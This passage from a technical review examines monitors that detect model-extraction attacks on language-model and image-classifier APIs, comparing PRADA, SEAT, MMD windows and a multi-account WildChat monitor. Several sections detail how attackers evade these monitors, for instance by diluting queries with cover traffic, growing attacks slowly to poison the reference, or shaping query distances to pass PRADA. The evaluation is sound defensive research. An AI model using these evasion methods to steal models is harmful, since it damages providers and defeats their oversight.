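Most of the monitors described so far were designed for image classifiers, and language-model APIs differ from these in ways that matter for detection. A chatbot returns text instead of one of a fixed set of classes, so PRADA has no predicted class to sort a client's queries by. Customers may ask about almost anything, so the provider has no obvious set of training data to show what a normal query looks like. Attackers also don't need to perturb inputs, because they can get as many real sentences as they want from the internet.

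*MeaeQ* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes an efficient extraction attack. The attacker starts with sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and uses a public language model to estimate how likely each one is to fit a description of the victim's task, such as "This is a movie review." The attacker keeps the sentences with a probability of at least 95%, groups them into as many clusters as the number of queries they plan to send, and sends the sentence closest to the centre of each cluster. The queries are relevant to the task but differ from one another, so a detector that counts near-duplicates finds few.

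The attack also needs few queries. Dai and colleagues tested it on classifiers built from BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and let the attacker see only the predicted label. With 191 queries, the copy of a hate-speech classifier agreed with the original on 75.8% of inputs, compared with 45.2% when the queries were randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences. Agreement reached 86.5% for a film-review classifier after 536 queries and 85.3% for a news classifier after 960.

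### Comparing a window of queries with past traffic

Liu and colleagues built a detector for such attacks from two existing tools. One is a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a text into an embedding. The other is MMD, which VarDetect uses to compare a client's images with the victim's training data. Liu and colleagues compare queries with past benign traffic instead, so they don't need that data. The detector works as follows:

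1. The provider embeds a store of past benign queries and scales every embedding to the same length.
2. It draws two random batches of 1,500 queries from the store and computes the squared MMD between them. It repeats this 1,000 times and sets the detection threshold at the 95th percentile of the results.
3. When a window of 1,500 new queries is complete, the provider embeds them, draws 20 benign batches of the same size and computes the squared MMD between the window and each batch.
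4. It averages the 20 results and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

The calculation leaves out each query's similarity to itself, so two benign batches score zero on average and the threshold only has to allow for random variation. The kernel is an average of four Gaussian kernels with widths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times a base width, which depends on the typical distance between benign embeddings.

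A threshold at the 95th percentile would normally produce false alarms on about 5% of benign windows. Liu and colleagues report 0.3% because of the averaging in step 4. The threshold reflects how much a single comparison varies, and the average of 20 comparisons varies less. When they used only one benign batch in step 3, the false alarm rate was 5.3%, and with five it was already 0.3%.

The detector takes little computation. In a test of 300 windows, it took about 1.3 seconds to process each window, including embedding the queries.

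### Fourteen pairs of attack and benign queries

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairs of data sets, each with one source of attack queries and one of benign queries. The attack queries come from four extraction methods:

- MeaeQ supplies four pairs, in which the benign queries are film reviews from two collections, news items and posts from a hate-speech data set.
- An earlier attack on BERT models supplies eight. The attacker sends either nonsensical strings of words or real Wikipedia sentences, and the benign queries belong to four language tasks.
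- Model Leeching, an attack on ChatGPT, supplies one. It takes questions from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension test, and wraps them in a fixed prompt template. The benign queries are the same kind of questions without the template.
- The last pair comes from an attack that generates medical questions to extract a model's medical knowledge. The benign queries are medical questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

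For each pair, Liu and colleagues used 80% of the benign queries as the provider's store and the rest as test traffic. They then made windows of only benign queries, only attack queries, or a mixture of the two. The mixtures represent an attacker who adds cover queries, or traffic pooled from many accounts, one of which is extracting the model. They made 50 windows of each type for every pair and repeated the experiment with three random splits of the data.

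They ran PRADA, SEAT and four other methods on the same windows, after adapting each to text embeddings and setting its threshold from benign queries. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query lies from the centre of the benign embeddings, allowing for how much they spread in each direction. Pseudo-energy groups the benign embeddings into clusters and scores a query by its distances to their centres. DATE trains a network to recognise normal text by having it detect replaced words. CAP, from a 2026 paper by Kulkarni, Boenisch and Dziedzic, measures how much of the embedding space a client's queries cover.

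The table gives the percentage of windows that each method flagged, averaged over the fourteen pairs.

| Method | Benign windows | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| DATE | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
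| Pseudo-energy | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| CAP, adapted | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted attacks than MMD did, but it also flagged about 142 of every 1,000 benign windows, while MMD flagged about three.

The averages hide large differences between the pairs. These are the detection rates of MMD for the two smallest shares of attack queries:

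| Attack queries | Benign queries | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions in a template | SQuAD questions | 100% | 100% |
| Generated medical questions | Medical questions from WildChat | 46.7% | 100% |
| MeaeQ | Film reviews (IMDB) | 100% | 100% |
| MeaeQ | Film reviews (SST-2) | 94.7% | 100% |
| MeaeQ | Hate-speech data set | 54.0% | 100% |
| MeaeQ | News | 28.0% | 99.3% |
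| Random words | Film reviews (SST-2) | 88.0% | 100% |
| Random words | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 65.3% | 100% |
| Random words | SQuAD | 86.0% | 100% |
| Random words | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 90.7% | 100% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Film reviews (SST-2) | 52.7% | 100% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 11.3% | 100% |
| Wikipedia sentences | SQuAD | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 4.0% | 51.3% |

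Two pairs account for almost all the misses at a 10% share. In both, the attacker sends text from Wikipedia, and the benign queries belong to tasks also built from Wikipedia articles. Real sentences were harder to detect than random words for all four BERT tasks. The result for medical questions, the only pair with benign queries from real chats, is uncertain because its standard deviation across the three splits was 37 points.

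### Why diluted attacks need large windows

Liu and colleagues varied the window size on five representative pairs. When 5% of queries were attack queries, the detection rate rose from 1.2% for windows of 100 queries to 74.4% for windows of 1,500. When 10% were, it rose from 4.8% to 93.6%. The false alarm rate stayed between 0% and 1.2%.

The definition of MMD as the distance between two average feature vectors explains why dilution hurts so much. Let μ_b be the average for benign queries and μ_a the average for attack queries. If a share ρ of the window comes from the attacker, the window's average is (1 − ρ)μ_b + ρμ_a, and its distance from the benign average is

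‖(1 − ρ)μ_b + ρμ_a − μ_b‖ = ρ‖μ_a − μ_b‖.

The detector uses the square of this distance, so the signal scales with ρ², where ρ is the share of attack queries in the window. A window with 10% attack queries gives 1/100 of the signal of a pure attack window, and one with 5% gives 1/400. Chance differences between benign batches shrink as 1/n, where n is the window size, so detection depends roughly on nρ². Increasing the window from 100 to 1,500 queries multiplies nρ² by 15, which lets the detector find attack shares about √15, or 3.9, times smaller.

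A larger window helps only if the attacker's share stays the same. If the attacker sends k queries in total, then ρ = k/n and nρ² = k²/n, which falls as the window grows. Suppose an attacker sends 960 queries, the largest number in the MeaeQ results above, through an API that receives a million queries a day. In a window covering the whole day, k²/n is 0.92, about the same as for a 10% share of a 100-query window, where the detector caught 4.8%. A provider with a lot of traffic would probably miss this attacker unless it examined smaller groups of accounts.

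Examining each account separately removes the dilution, but with the standard window, an attacker who needs only 960 queries finishes before the monitor makes its first decision. A smaller window would work better. In the five-pair test, the monitor flagged nearly every window in which at least half of the queries came from the attacker, even when the window held only 100 queries. An alarm after 100 queries would come early in the film-review and news attacks, but after more than half of the 191 queries against the hate-speech model.

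A provider can also catch more diluted attacks by lowering the threshold. Moving it from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised the detection rate at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 1.6%. The detection rate also depended on the encoder, ranging from 52.0% to 72.1% across five encoders at a 5% share over all fourteen pairs, while the false alarm rate never exceeded 1.7%.

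### PRADA, SEAT and CAP on text

Liu and colleagues also ran the earlier detectors with their original scores and units of decision, as far as text allowed. The original PRADA raised an alarm on 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attack streams, so its alarms did not distinguish attacks from benign use. SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign accounts and 15.0% of attackers. Its false alarm rate in the original evaluation, on image accounts, was reported as below 0.05%.

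PRADA relies on the distances between an honest client's queries being close to normally distributed, which apparently isn't true of embedded text queries. People often ask several questions about one subject and then change to another, which would produce some very short distances and some long ones. The attack queries, like natural images, lack the spike in distances that perturbation produces.

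SEAT fails for a related reason. It relies on attackers sending more similar pairs of queries than honest clients do, but on text they often send fewer. Benign queries to a film-review classifier are all about films, while sentences from Wikipedia may be about anything. In the version adapted to text, raising an alarm only for too many similar pairs caught 64.3% of pure attack windows. Raising it for too few as well caught all of them, so about a third of the attack windows had unusually few similar pairs. This also increased the false alarm rate from 7.0% to 13.0%.

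A detector that flags scores both above and below the benign range can miss some mixtures of attack and benign queries. When Wikipedia sentences, the attack queries, made up 25% of the queries to the SST-2 film-review model, the adapted PRADA flagged 68.7% of windows. At 50% it flagged none, and at 100% it flagged all of them. Most likely, a small share of attack queries pushes the score out of the benign range on one side and a large share pushes it out on the other, while an even mixture happens to fall inside it. An attacker who found such a mixture would need only one cover query for each attack query.

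A separate experiment also found that PRADA misses attacks on language models. In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied models that grade other models' answers. Companies use these models to evaluate and train chatbots. The attack chooses queries that vary in meaning and that the copy is uncertain about. Sun and colleagues embedded the queries, applied PRADA's normality test and set its threshold from benign queries. The attack's scores were well above the threshold, so the test raised no alarm. The researchers attribute this to the variety of the queries, which keeps them from forming tight clusters. They have an interest in showing that their attack evades detection, but their result agrees with what Liu and colleagues found while testing a defence.

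The poor results for CAP are harder to interpret, because its designers didn't build it to raise alarms. CAP protects language models that a provider has adapted to a task by tuning a prompt, and it distorts answers according to how much of the embedding space a client has explored. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the original results, this reduced the accuracy of attackers' copies from 86.0–93.6% to about 51–53%, while legitimate users still got 78.5–88.2%. When the coverage measure was used only as an alarm, with its original score, it flagged 21.4% of attackers and 1.9% of benign users. A defence that distorts answers gradually can work with such a weak signal, but a provider could not use the signal to decide which accounts to close.

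### Different sources of text

Attack and benign queries in these experiments mostly come from different public data sets, so the detector may be recognising the data set instead of the attack. For example, any method that compares meanings should be able to tell benign film reviews from an attacker's encyclopaedia sentences. The detector's weak results when both kinds of query draw on Wikipedia support this reading. Even then, it flagged every window that contained only attack queries, so some difference remained, perhaps in how the attack forms its questions.

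The Model Leeching pair controls for the subject, since both sides use SQuAD questions, and the detector was perfect on it even at a 5% share. But the obvious difference between the two sides is the template. Many legitimate applications also wrap their users' questions in a fixed prompt, so the detector might flag an honest developer too. An attacker could vary the wording or leave the template out.

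The benign windows were also unusually easy to classify. They came from a random split of the same data set as the provider's store, so they differed from it only by chance. A real service's past traffic is a mixture from many kinds of customers, and a tax adviser who asks only about tax law differs from that mixture in much the same way as an attacker who asks only about medicine. The 0.3% false alarm rate is therefore weak evidence of the rate for windows taken from single accounts. To separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the source, a test would need honest clients whose text comes from somewhere else, such as IMDB reviews sent to a model whose reference traffic is SST-2. The detector might well flag those clients, because IMDB texts are full reviews and SST-2 texts are mostly short extracts.

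The benign windows also provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Fifty windows of 1,500 queries contain 75,000 queries, but a fifth of the 120,000 training texts that Dai and colleagues list for the news data set is only 24,000. Windows from one split must therefore share many queries, and they tend to succeed or fail together. On the medical pair, for example, Mahalanobis distance had a false alarm rate of 33.3% with a standard deviation of 47.1 points, which is what results when the detector flags all 50 windows in one split and none in the other two. MMD had no such bad split, but the fourteen pairs use only about ten different benign sets, so there were only about 30 splits. Finding no bad splits among 30 is compatible with a true rate of bad splits as high as 10%.

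Most of the victim models were also older than the products providers now want to protect. Twelve of the fourteen pairs come from attacks on BERT-style models with narrow tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out multi-turn conversations, queries in which the model uses tools, and much of the variety of production traffic. In a long conversation, each message depends on the ones before it, so a monitor that embeds messages one by one may give a short reply such as "make it shorter" an embedding that has little to do with the conversation's subject.

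## False alarms and late alarms: how detectors are scored and what real traffic shows

PRADA's false alarm rates are per chunk of 50 queries, while those of Liu and colleagues are per window of 1,500. An honest client who sends 6,000 queries fills 120 chunks but only four windows, so PRADA has 30 times as many chances to raise a false alarm.

### Converting false alarm rates to one unit

If a detector raises a false alarm on a share f of benign units, and the units are independent, a client who sends n benign units has a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of causing at least one false alarm. The table applies this formula to an honest client who sends 6,000 queries. Pal and colleagues published only whether each kind of client set off VarDetect, so the VarDetect row uses the rate that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured.

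| Detector and victim model | Published false alarm rate | Units in 6,000 queries | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, traffic signs, δ = 0.90 | 0.6% of chunks of 50 queries | 120 | 51% |
| FDINet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7–4.1% of batches of 50 queries | 120 | 87–99% |
| HODA, CIFAR-10, 11 snapshots | 0.02% of clients who send 100 queries | 60 | 1.2% |
| VarDetect, CIFAR-10 | 0.13% of clients who send 500 queries | 12 | 1.5% |
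| MMD, text | 0.3% of windows of 1,500 queries | 4 | 1.2% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because false alarms tend to cluster within clients. PRADA's traffic-sign test had 20 honest clients who sent about 2,400 chunks in all, so a rate of 0.6% means about 15 flagged chunks. Depending on whether those chunks came from one client or 15, between 5% and 75% of the clients had a false alarm. Clustering is likely because PRADA tests a client's whole history, so a stream that has just fallen below the threshold will usually stay there for a while. A provider needs the rate per client to know how many customers it would wrongly accuse, and can't calculate it from the rate per chunk alone.

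### When attackers are rare

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, and 50 of them are extracting its model. Its monitor catches 90% of attackers and flags 1% of honest accounts. The provider gets 45 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones (1% of 99,950), so only one flagged account in 23 belongs to an attacker. In general, if a share π of accounts are attackers, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are true is

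πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

With 5,000 attackers among the 100,000 accounts, the same monitor would raise 4,500 true alarms and 950 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be true. With only 50 attackers, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.045% for half of the alarms to be true.

Even a test with no false alarms needs about 6,700 independent honest clients to rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.045% with 95% confidence. PRADA's designers simulated 30 honest clients, and Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 for each model. But those 10,000 clients all drew their images from one test set, so they provide little evidence about customers with other data.

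How often the monitor judges accounts matters as much as its false alarm rate. If it judges every account once a week, the 1,000 false alarms come every week, and reviewing them at 15 minutes per account would take 250 hours, more than six people's full-time work. The provider could wait until an account has raised alarms in two separate weeks. If the weeks were independent, this would leave about 40 true alarms and 10 false ones. But an honest customer with unusual data will probably have unusual data in the second week too, so the real number of false alarms would be much higher than 10.

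### What the attacker has when the alarm goes off

Pal and colleagues measured how much an attacker learns before detection, which a delay counted in queries doesn't show. They blocked each attacker as soon as VarDetect raised an alarm, trained a copy on the answers collected by then, and compared it with a copy from an undisturbed attack of 100,000 queries. The table gives the accuracy of the copies without and with the monitor.

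| Victim model | Random images | Perturbed copies of real images | Natural photographs from outside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 25.3% → 7.6% | 84.7% → 75.5% | 80.8% → 12.2% |
| Traffic signs | 69.1% → 5.2% | 90.4% → 54.1% | 84.5% → 6.7% |
| House numbers | 50.7% → 14.6% | 71.1% → 41.4% | 82.5% → 15.7% |

The undefended accuracies for natural photographs come from the article's extended results. The main table gives 81.1%, 94.0% and 92.6%, which are probably transcription errors because they match the copies' transfer rates in the extended results.

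On Fashion-MNIST, blocking the attacker left the copy trained on natural photographs almost useless, with accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The copy trained on perturbed images lost only nine percentage points. Pal and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it probably comes from the attacks' first queries. VarDetect needs 100 queries before it can raise an alarm, and by then the perturbation attacker has the victim's labels for real pictures of clothing, which make a small but suitable training set. Fashion-MNIST is easy enough that such a set can train a fairly accurate copy, and even 10,000 queries without the monitor raised accuracy to only 80.9%. The attacker using natural photographs starts with pictures of things like dogs and buildings, and clothing labels for these teach the copy little. That attack needs thousands of queries to work, and reached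 71.8% after 10,000.

However, the 75.5% overstates what the attacker gained from the API, because someone who owns pictures of clothing can label them and train a model without it. The damage from a late alarm is the difference between the copy the attacker had when blocked and the model they could have trained anyway. The study did not measure this difference.

Transfer rates also need a baseline. With the monitor running, the copy trained on random images classified Fashion-MNIST worse than guessing, yet 42.4% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled the victim. The changes to the images may have been large enough to cause mistakes whichever model produced them. In one perturbation attack on the house-number model, the transfer rate was higher with the monitor (50.0%) than without it (39.8%). Measuring how often random noise of the same size fools the victim would show how much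 of each rate depends on the copy.

It is also unclear which threshold produced these results. Pal and colleagues say in both the main text and the appendix that they blocked attackers at 0.25. The captions of the extended tables give 0.5, but the blocked copies have the same accuracies as in the main tables. The difference matters because, in the test with unseen classes, only the 0.5 threshold raised no false alarms.

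*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, an October 2026 preprint by Snigdha Chandan Khilar, an independent researcher, includes a similar measurement for language models. Khilar trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, on the questions and answers an attacker would have collected, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It solved 3.5% of them before this training and gained 7.5 points from 1,000 queries, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. The attack sent about 1,640 queries a week, so even when a monitor raised the alarm at the end of the first week, the copy had already gained an estimated 8.8 points. Another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solved about a third of the problems before training. It gained 9.8 points from 100 queries and no more from 900, probably because the examples only taught it the expected form of the answers. A monitor that needs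 100 queries before it can raise an alarm could not have prevented any of that gain. The answers came from existing data sets, not from a live victim model, and each result rests on two or three training runs.

### Replaying real chat logs

Khilar built a monitor for attackers who use many accounts and tested it on WildChat conversations, treating each hashed IP address (a code that stands for the user's internet address without revealing it) as one account. The development data had about a million English messages that 98,331 accounts sent between April 2023 and April 2024. The last 24 weeks served as test weeks.

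In each test, 50 simulated attackers took the place of 50 honest accounts. Each sent about as many messages as a typical honest account that week, and together they sent about 1,640. Their prompts came from public collections of maths questions, coding tasks and general instructions, or from real users' messages. Khilar scored every set of accounts with and without the attackers and counted a detection only if the alarm went off with them and not without them, which excluded alarms that honest traffic would have caused anyway.

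The monitor looks for groups of accounts that are unusual in the same way. It works as follows each week:

1. It embeds every message and summarises each account as a vector that describes its mix of topics.
2. It measures how each account's vector differs from the traffic of the previous four weeks, so that topics which are always popular don't count.
3. It compares the accounts with one another and picks out the group with the strongest shared difference.
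4. It gives the group a score, called the two-scale score, which is high if the messages share a broad topic without being near-copies of each other.
5. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds 99% of the scores from past weeks, which should produce false alarms about 1% of the time.

A single person with a strong interest can disrupt the third step. Suppose a chess player differs from normal traffic by (10, 0) on the topics of chess and maths, and three attackers each differ by (0, 2). Each pair of accounts is scored by the dot product of their vectors, so the chess player scores 100 with themselves, while each attacker scores 4 with themselves and with each other attacker. The strongest pattern in the table of scores is the chess player alone, with a strength of 100, while the attackers' pattern has a strength of 12. A later version, called hollowed selection, deletes each account's score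 with itself and scales all the vectors to the same length. The chess player then has no connection to anyone, and the three attackers form the strongest group.

The table shows how the first version and four simpler monitors performed on the development weeks. All had thresholds meant to produce 1% false alarms.

| Monitor | Attack-free windows flagged | Generated maths questions caught | Generated coding tasks caught | Random real messages caught |
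|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale score for a group | 0.7% | 93% | 62% | 1% |
| Shift in all traffic together | 4.1% | 71% | 46% | 0% |
| MMD | 11.6% | 60% | 32% | 1% |
| Strongest pattern, without the two-scale score | 7.8% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Each account alone | 5.3% | 1% or less | 0% | 0% |

Monitoring each account alone caught almost nothing because each attacker sent only about 33 messages a week, and 33 maths questions look much like a student's homework. Khilar did not run PRADA or SEAT, but PRADA would not test such an account until its fourth week, and a single account would need about 45 weeks to fill one of Liu's windows. Some real attackers send far more. According to Khilar, the largest extraction campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 sent more than 151 million exchanges in three months through more than 3,500 accounts, or several hundred a day each. A volume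 limit would catch that campaign, but not another that forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six a day each.

The MMD row supports the earlier doubt about Liu and colleagues' 0.3% on public data sets, with a looser threshold. Khilar's version used a different sentence encoder and smaller reference batches, which may explain part of the gap, but real traffic also changes from week to week.

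#### Thresholds that go out of date

These changes had the clearest effect when Khilar set the thresholds once, using early weeks. Alarms then went off in 12% of later attack-free weeks, 12 times the intended rate. Some later weeks contained more extreme users than any of the early ones, and the mix of topics had shifted from the old reference.

A common shortcut for providers with few past weeks of traffic is to create artificial weeks by drawing accounts at random from the whole history, which makes the problem worse. Random drawing breaks up the groups that make honest traffic hard to judge, such as a class of students who all ask about the same homework on the same evening. The artificial weeks then look calmer than real ones, so the threshold ends up too low. Khilar got better results by using whole past weeks and comparing each one with the four weeks before it.

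Windows from the same week share accounts and events, so, as in the text experiments, there are fewer independent tests than windows. In one experiment, two versions of the monitor raised no false alarms in 960 attack-free windows. Because these windows came from only 24 weeks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 12%.

#### One test on unseen weeks

Khilar had made many design choices after seeing results on the same 24 weeks, so those results are probably too good. To correct for this, Khilar froze the whole method, wrote down 13 predictions, and then ran the method once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The thresholds came only from the 31 weeks before those 17.

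The three main versions of the monitor flagged 1.8% to 1.9% of attack-free windows, about twice the intended rate. With another sentence encoder, they flagged 0% to 1.3% and still caught 86% to 100% of the attacks that sent generated maths questions. The false alarms fell in only two or three of the 17 weeks (12% to 18%). At a rate of 1.8% per week, a provider that ran the monitor for 16 weeks would have about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm, and Khilar's attack-free runs produced one about that often.

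The preprint has one author and has probably not been through peer review. Khilar published the code and a record of 184 predictions, 74 of which failed. No outside party recorded when Khilar made the predictions, but the number of failures is some evidence against selective reporting.

#### Customers who test the model

Many honest customers run a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, to decide whether a model is good enough to buy. Khilar simulated customers who sent the GSM8K test questions from 3 or 10 accounts. The two-scale monitor flagged them in 79% to 80% of the development weeks, as often as it flagged attackers, and 87% to 88% of the time on the 17 later weeks. Tests covering many subjects raised alarms in only 2% to 7% of the development weeks.

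The 1.8% measures only how often the logged chat traffic alone set off the monitor, so it doesn't include these alarms. If a customer ran a maths benchmark every week, the monitor would raise a false alarm almost every week.

The monitor was supposed to recognise generated training data, which covers one topic without repeating itself, but in Khilar's own tests it caught attackers with human-written maths questions more often than those with generated ones (94% against 79%). It was detecting groups that ask about something other users rarely ask about, and a benchmark run fits that description. A classifier trained to tell data-set questions from chat messages caught no attackers at a 1% false alarm rate, because every week, the accounts that looked most like a data set belonged to honest users.

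### What consumer chat can't show about API customers

WildChat contains messages that people typed to a chatbot, while most API customers are developers whose programs send the queries. A program may wrap every query in the same template, process a backlog overnight or run the same test after each update. These customers probably look more like attackers than chatbot users do, so false alarm rates measured on WildChat are likely too low for an API. Traffic to the same service can also change over time. Khilar measured how strongly honest accounts moved together by comparing each week with a copy in which the messages were shuffled between accounts. In the development weeks, the strongest pattern was 1.14 times as strong as in the shuffled data, and in the later weeks it was 2.22 times as strong.

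Hashed addresses are poor substitutes for accounts. An office or university may put hundreds of people behind one address, so they look like one account with a broad mix of topics. Someone using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's own address, may look like several accounts with the same interests, much like a group of attackers. API providers have account names, payment details and keys, so they would not have this problem in the same form, although attackers can still create false accounts.

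Attackers also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window, far more than they would at a large provider, where 50 attackers among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. When attackers made up 2.5% or less of the accounts, Khilar found no version of the monitor that both caught them and kept false alarms low. In larger populations, the attackers' group still scored high enough to raise an alarm, but the monitor picked out other groups instead. Khilar estimates that one version would flag about 160 honest accounts a week among 100,000.

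The tests also leave out accounts that sent fewer than ten messages in a week, and a patient attacker could stay below that limit. Finally, nobody has checked the logs for real extraction, so some of the supposed false alarms may have been correct.

### When the reference already contains an attack

Most monitors learn what is normal from past traffic, so an undetected attack can become part of that reference. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding attack queries to the benign reference and setting the threshold again. The table gives the share of windows the detector flagged, averaged over the fourteen pairs of data sets.

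| Attack queries in the reference | Benign windows | Windows with 5% attack queries | Windows with 10% attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The earlier formula for diluted attacks explains the pattern. A window with a share ρ of attack queries lies ρ‖μ_a − μ_b‖ from a clean reference, where μ_a and μ_b are the average feature vectors of attack and benign queries. If a share c of the reference also comes from attackers, the distance becomes

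|ρ − c| · ‖μ_a − μ_b‖.

The distance between a window and the reference depends only on the difference between their shares of attack queries. A benign window is as far from a reference with 5% attack queries as a window with 5% attack queries is from a clean reference, and the detector flagged about the same percentage of windows in both cases (62.7% and 59.7%). When the window and the reference have the same share of attack queries, the distance is zero, and the detector flagged almost nothing. It still flagged every window that consisted only of attack queries.

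An attack could reach 5% of the reference more easily on a small service. The largest of the MeaeQ attacks above sent 960 queries, which would make up 5% of a history of 19,200. A specialised classifier with few customers might well have a history that short. On a chatbot with millions of users, an attacker would have to send far more queries to reach 5%.

Contamination made Khilar's monitors miss attacks, whereas it made Liu and colleagues' method flag honest clients. The difference comes from how each method sets its threshold. Liu and colleagues compare batches drawn from the same contaminated reference. These batches resemble each other, so the threshold stays low while honest windows differ more from the reference. Khilar sets the threshold from the scores of past weeks, and weeks that contain an attack score high, which raises the threshold.

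An attacker can exploit this by starting small. In Khilar's simulations, an attack that grew steadily over the eight calibration weeks was caught only 12% of the time once it reached full size, compared with 95% when it started abruptly. On the 17 later weeks, the detection rate fell from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection and from 89% to 0% for another version. A longer history doesn't necessarily help, because if the threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, an attack that affects more than 1% of past windows can set the threshold by itself.

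A provider therefore has to choose between a fixed reference, which goes out of date and causes false alarms, and an updated one, which can come to include an attacker's queries. When Khilar compared the slowly growing attack with a reference fixed from early weeks, the detection rate rose from 12% to 44%, but the false alarm rate was 5.2%. Khilar suggests keeping a fixed copy alongside the updated one and checking how the threshold moves. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from trusted queries and controlling what enters the reference later. Neither study tested these combinations.

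### What a fair test would report

A fair test would count false alarms per honest account over a fixed period, such as a month. The published results would include the number of independent accounts and weeks tested, and the number of true and false alarms for a realistic share of attackers. Readers could then compare a detector that has a 1% false-alarm rate per account with one that has a 0.3% rate per window by how many customers each would wrongly flag.

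The honest accounts should come from sources other than the reference data and include the customers most likely to set off false alarms, such as those who run benchmarks, send queries through a template or process a large backlog. Researchers should report results for each of these groups separately, because an average over thousands of ordinary users can hide the fact that a detector flags every customer who runs a benchmark.

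To measure late alarms, the evaluator would train a copy on the answers the attacker had received when the alarm went off, then compare it with a copy from an undisturbed attack and with a model trained on the attacker's own data without the API. The test should cover several common attacks, since an alarm at query 100 can stop one and come too late for another.

Researchers should set the thresholds using earlier traffic, then test them once on later traffic not used in the design. They should repeat the test with known amounts of attack traffic in the reference. Khilar's study meets several of these conditions, but it covered chatbot users instead of API customers. Only providers have the logs to repeat the study on their own traffic.

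## Experiments with attackers who know the detector

Most of the detection rates so far are for attackers who did not try to avoid detection. Some of the same papers also test adaptive attackers, who know how the detector works and change their queries to get past it. To evade a detector, an attacker has to send more queries, use more accounts or accept a worse copy. How much harder this makes the attack matters as much as the detection rate, because a monitor can protect the model without ever raising an alarm if it makes copying more expensive than the copy is worth.

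### Imitating an honest client's distances

PRADA raises an alarm when the distances between a client's queries no longer form a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knows the algorithm and even the detection threshold, which a provider would normally keep secret. They followed Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that designers should assume the opponent knows how the system works. Their attacker sends cover queries whose distances fill the gaps in the curve until the full set of distances passes the normality test.

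| Victim model | Attack | Attack queries | Cover queries needed | Queries sent per attack query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Papernot's attack | 1,600 | 14,274 | 9.9 |
| Digits | T-RND | 1,600 | 4,764 | 4.0 |
| Digits | Line search | 10,000 | 79,980 | 9.0 |
| Signs | Papernot's attack | 6,680 | 41,160 | 7.2 |
| Signs | T-RND | 6,680 | 19,986 | 4.0 |
| Signs | COLOR | 6,680 | 39,972 | 7.0 |
| Signs | Line search | 10,000 | 99,990 | 11.0 |

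The attacker needs several cover queries for each attack query because only a limited share of a bell curve's values fall in any narrow band, and a perturbation attack puts most of its distances in one such band. If an honest client would have a tenth of their distances there, the attacker needs nine cover queries for each attack query. Papernot's attack on digits roughly matched this, with attack queries making up 10% of the final stream. T-RND takes longer steps, closer to natural distances, which is probably why it needed the fewest cover queries.

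Juuti and colleagues call these figures an estimated lower bound because they chose the distances directly and never found images that produce them. A real cover image would have to be in a particular class and at a particular distance from the images already stored there. Their simple attempts to make such images failed. Some produced a second peak in the distribution of distances, and a more selective search soon had to check thousands of images to find a usable one.

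However, the figures are a lower bound only for this way of evading PRADA. The T-RND results on traffic signs show that an attacker whose steps are as long as natural distances may need no cover queries. Juuti and colleagues give no figure for how much such long steps would harm the copy. Attackers who send natural photographs need no cover queries either, and their copies tend to be better.

### Diluting the attack with genuine images

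Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect, which compares a client's last 100 queries with the training data, against two adaptive attackers. The first knows about the 100-query queue and mixes attack queries with genuine images from the victim's domain. This mixture also represents an account shared by several people, only some of whom are attacking the model.

On the clothing model, VarDetect missed all three kinds of attacker when attack queries made up 5% of the stream, and caught all three at 15%. Across the three victim models, the only attacker it missed at 15% was the one who sent natural photographs to the traffic-sign model, and it caught that attacker at 25%.

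Pal and colleagues conclude that the monitor multiplies the attacker's queries by 4 to 6.67. These numbers correspond to streams in which 25% and 15% of the queries were attack queries, and VarDetect mostly still caught the attacker at those shares. Escaping detection takes more queries. On the clothing model, the attacker needed more than 6.67 and at most 20 total queries per attack query. For natural photographs on traffic signs, the number needed was between 4 and 6.67.

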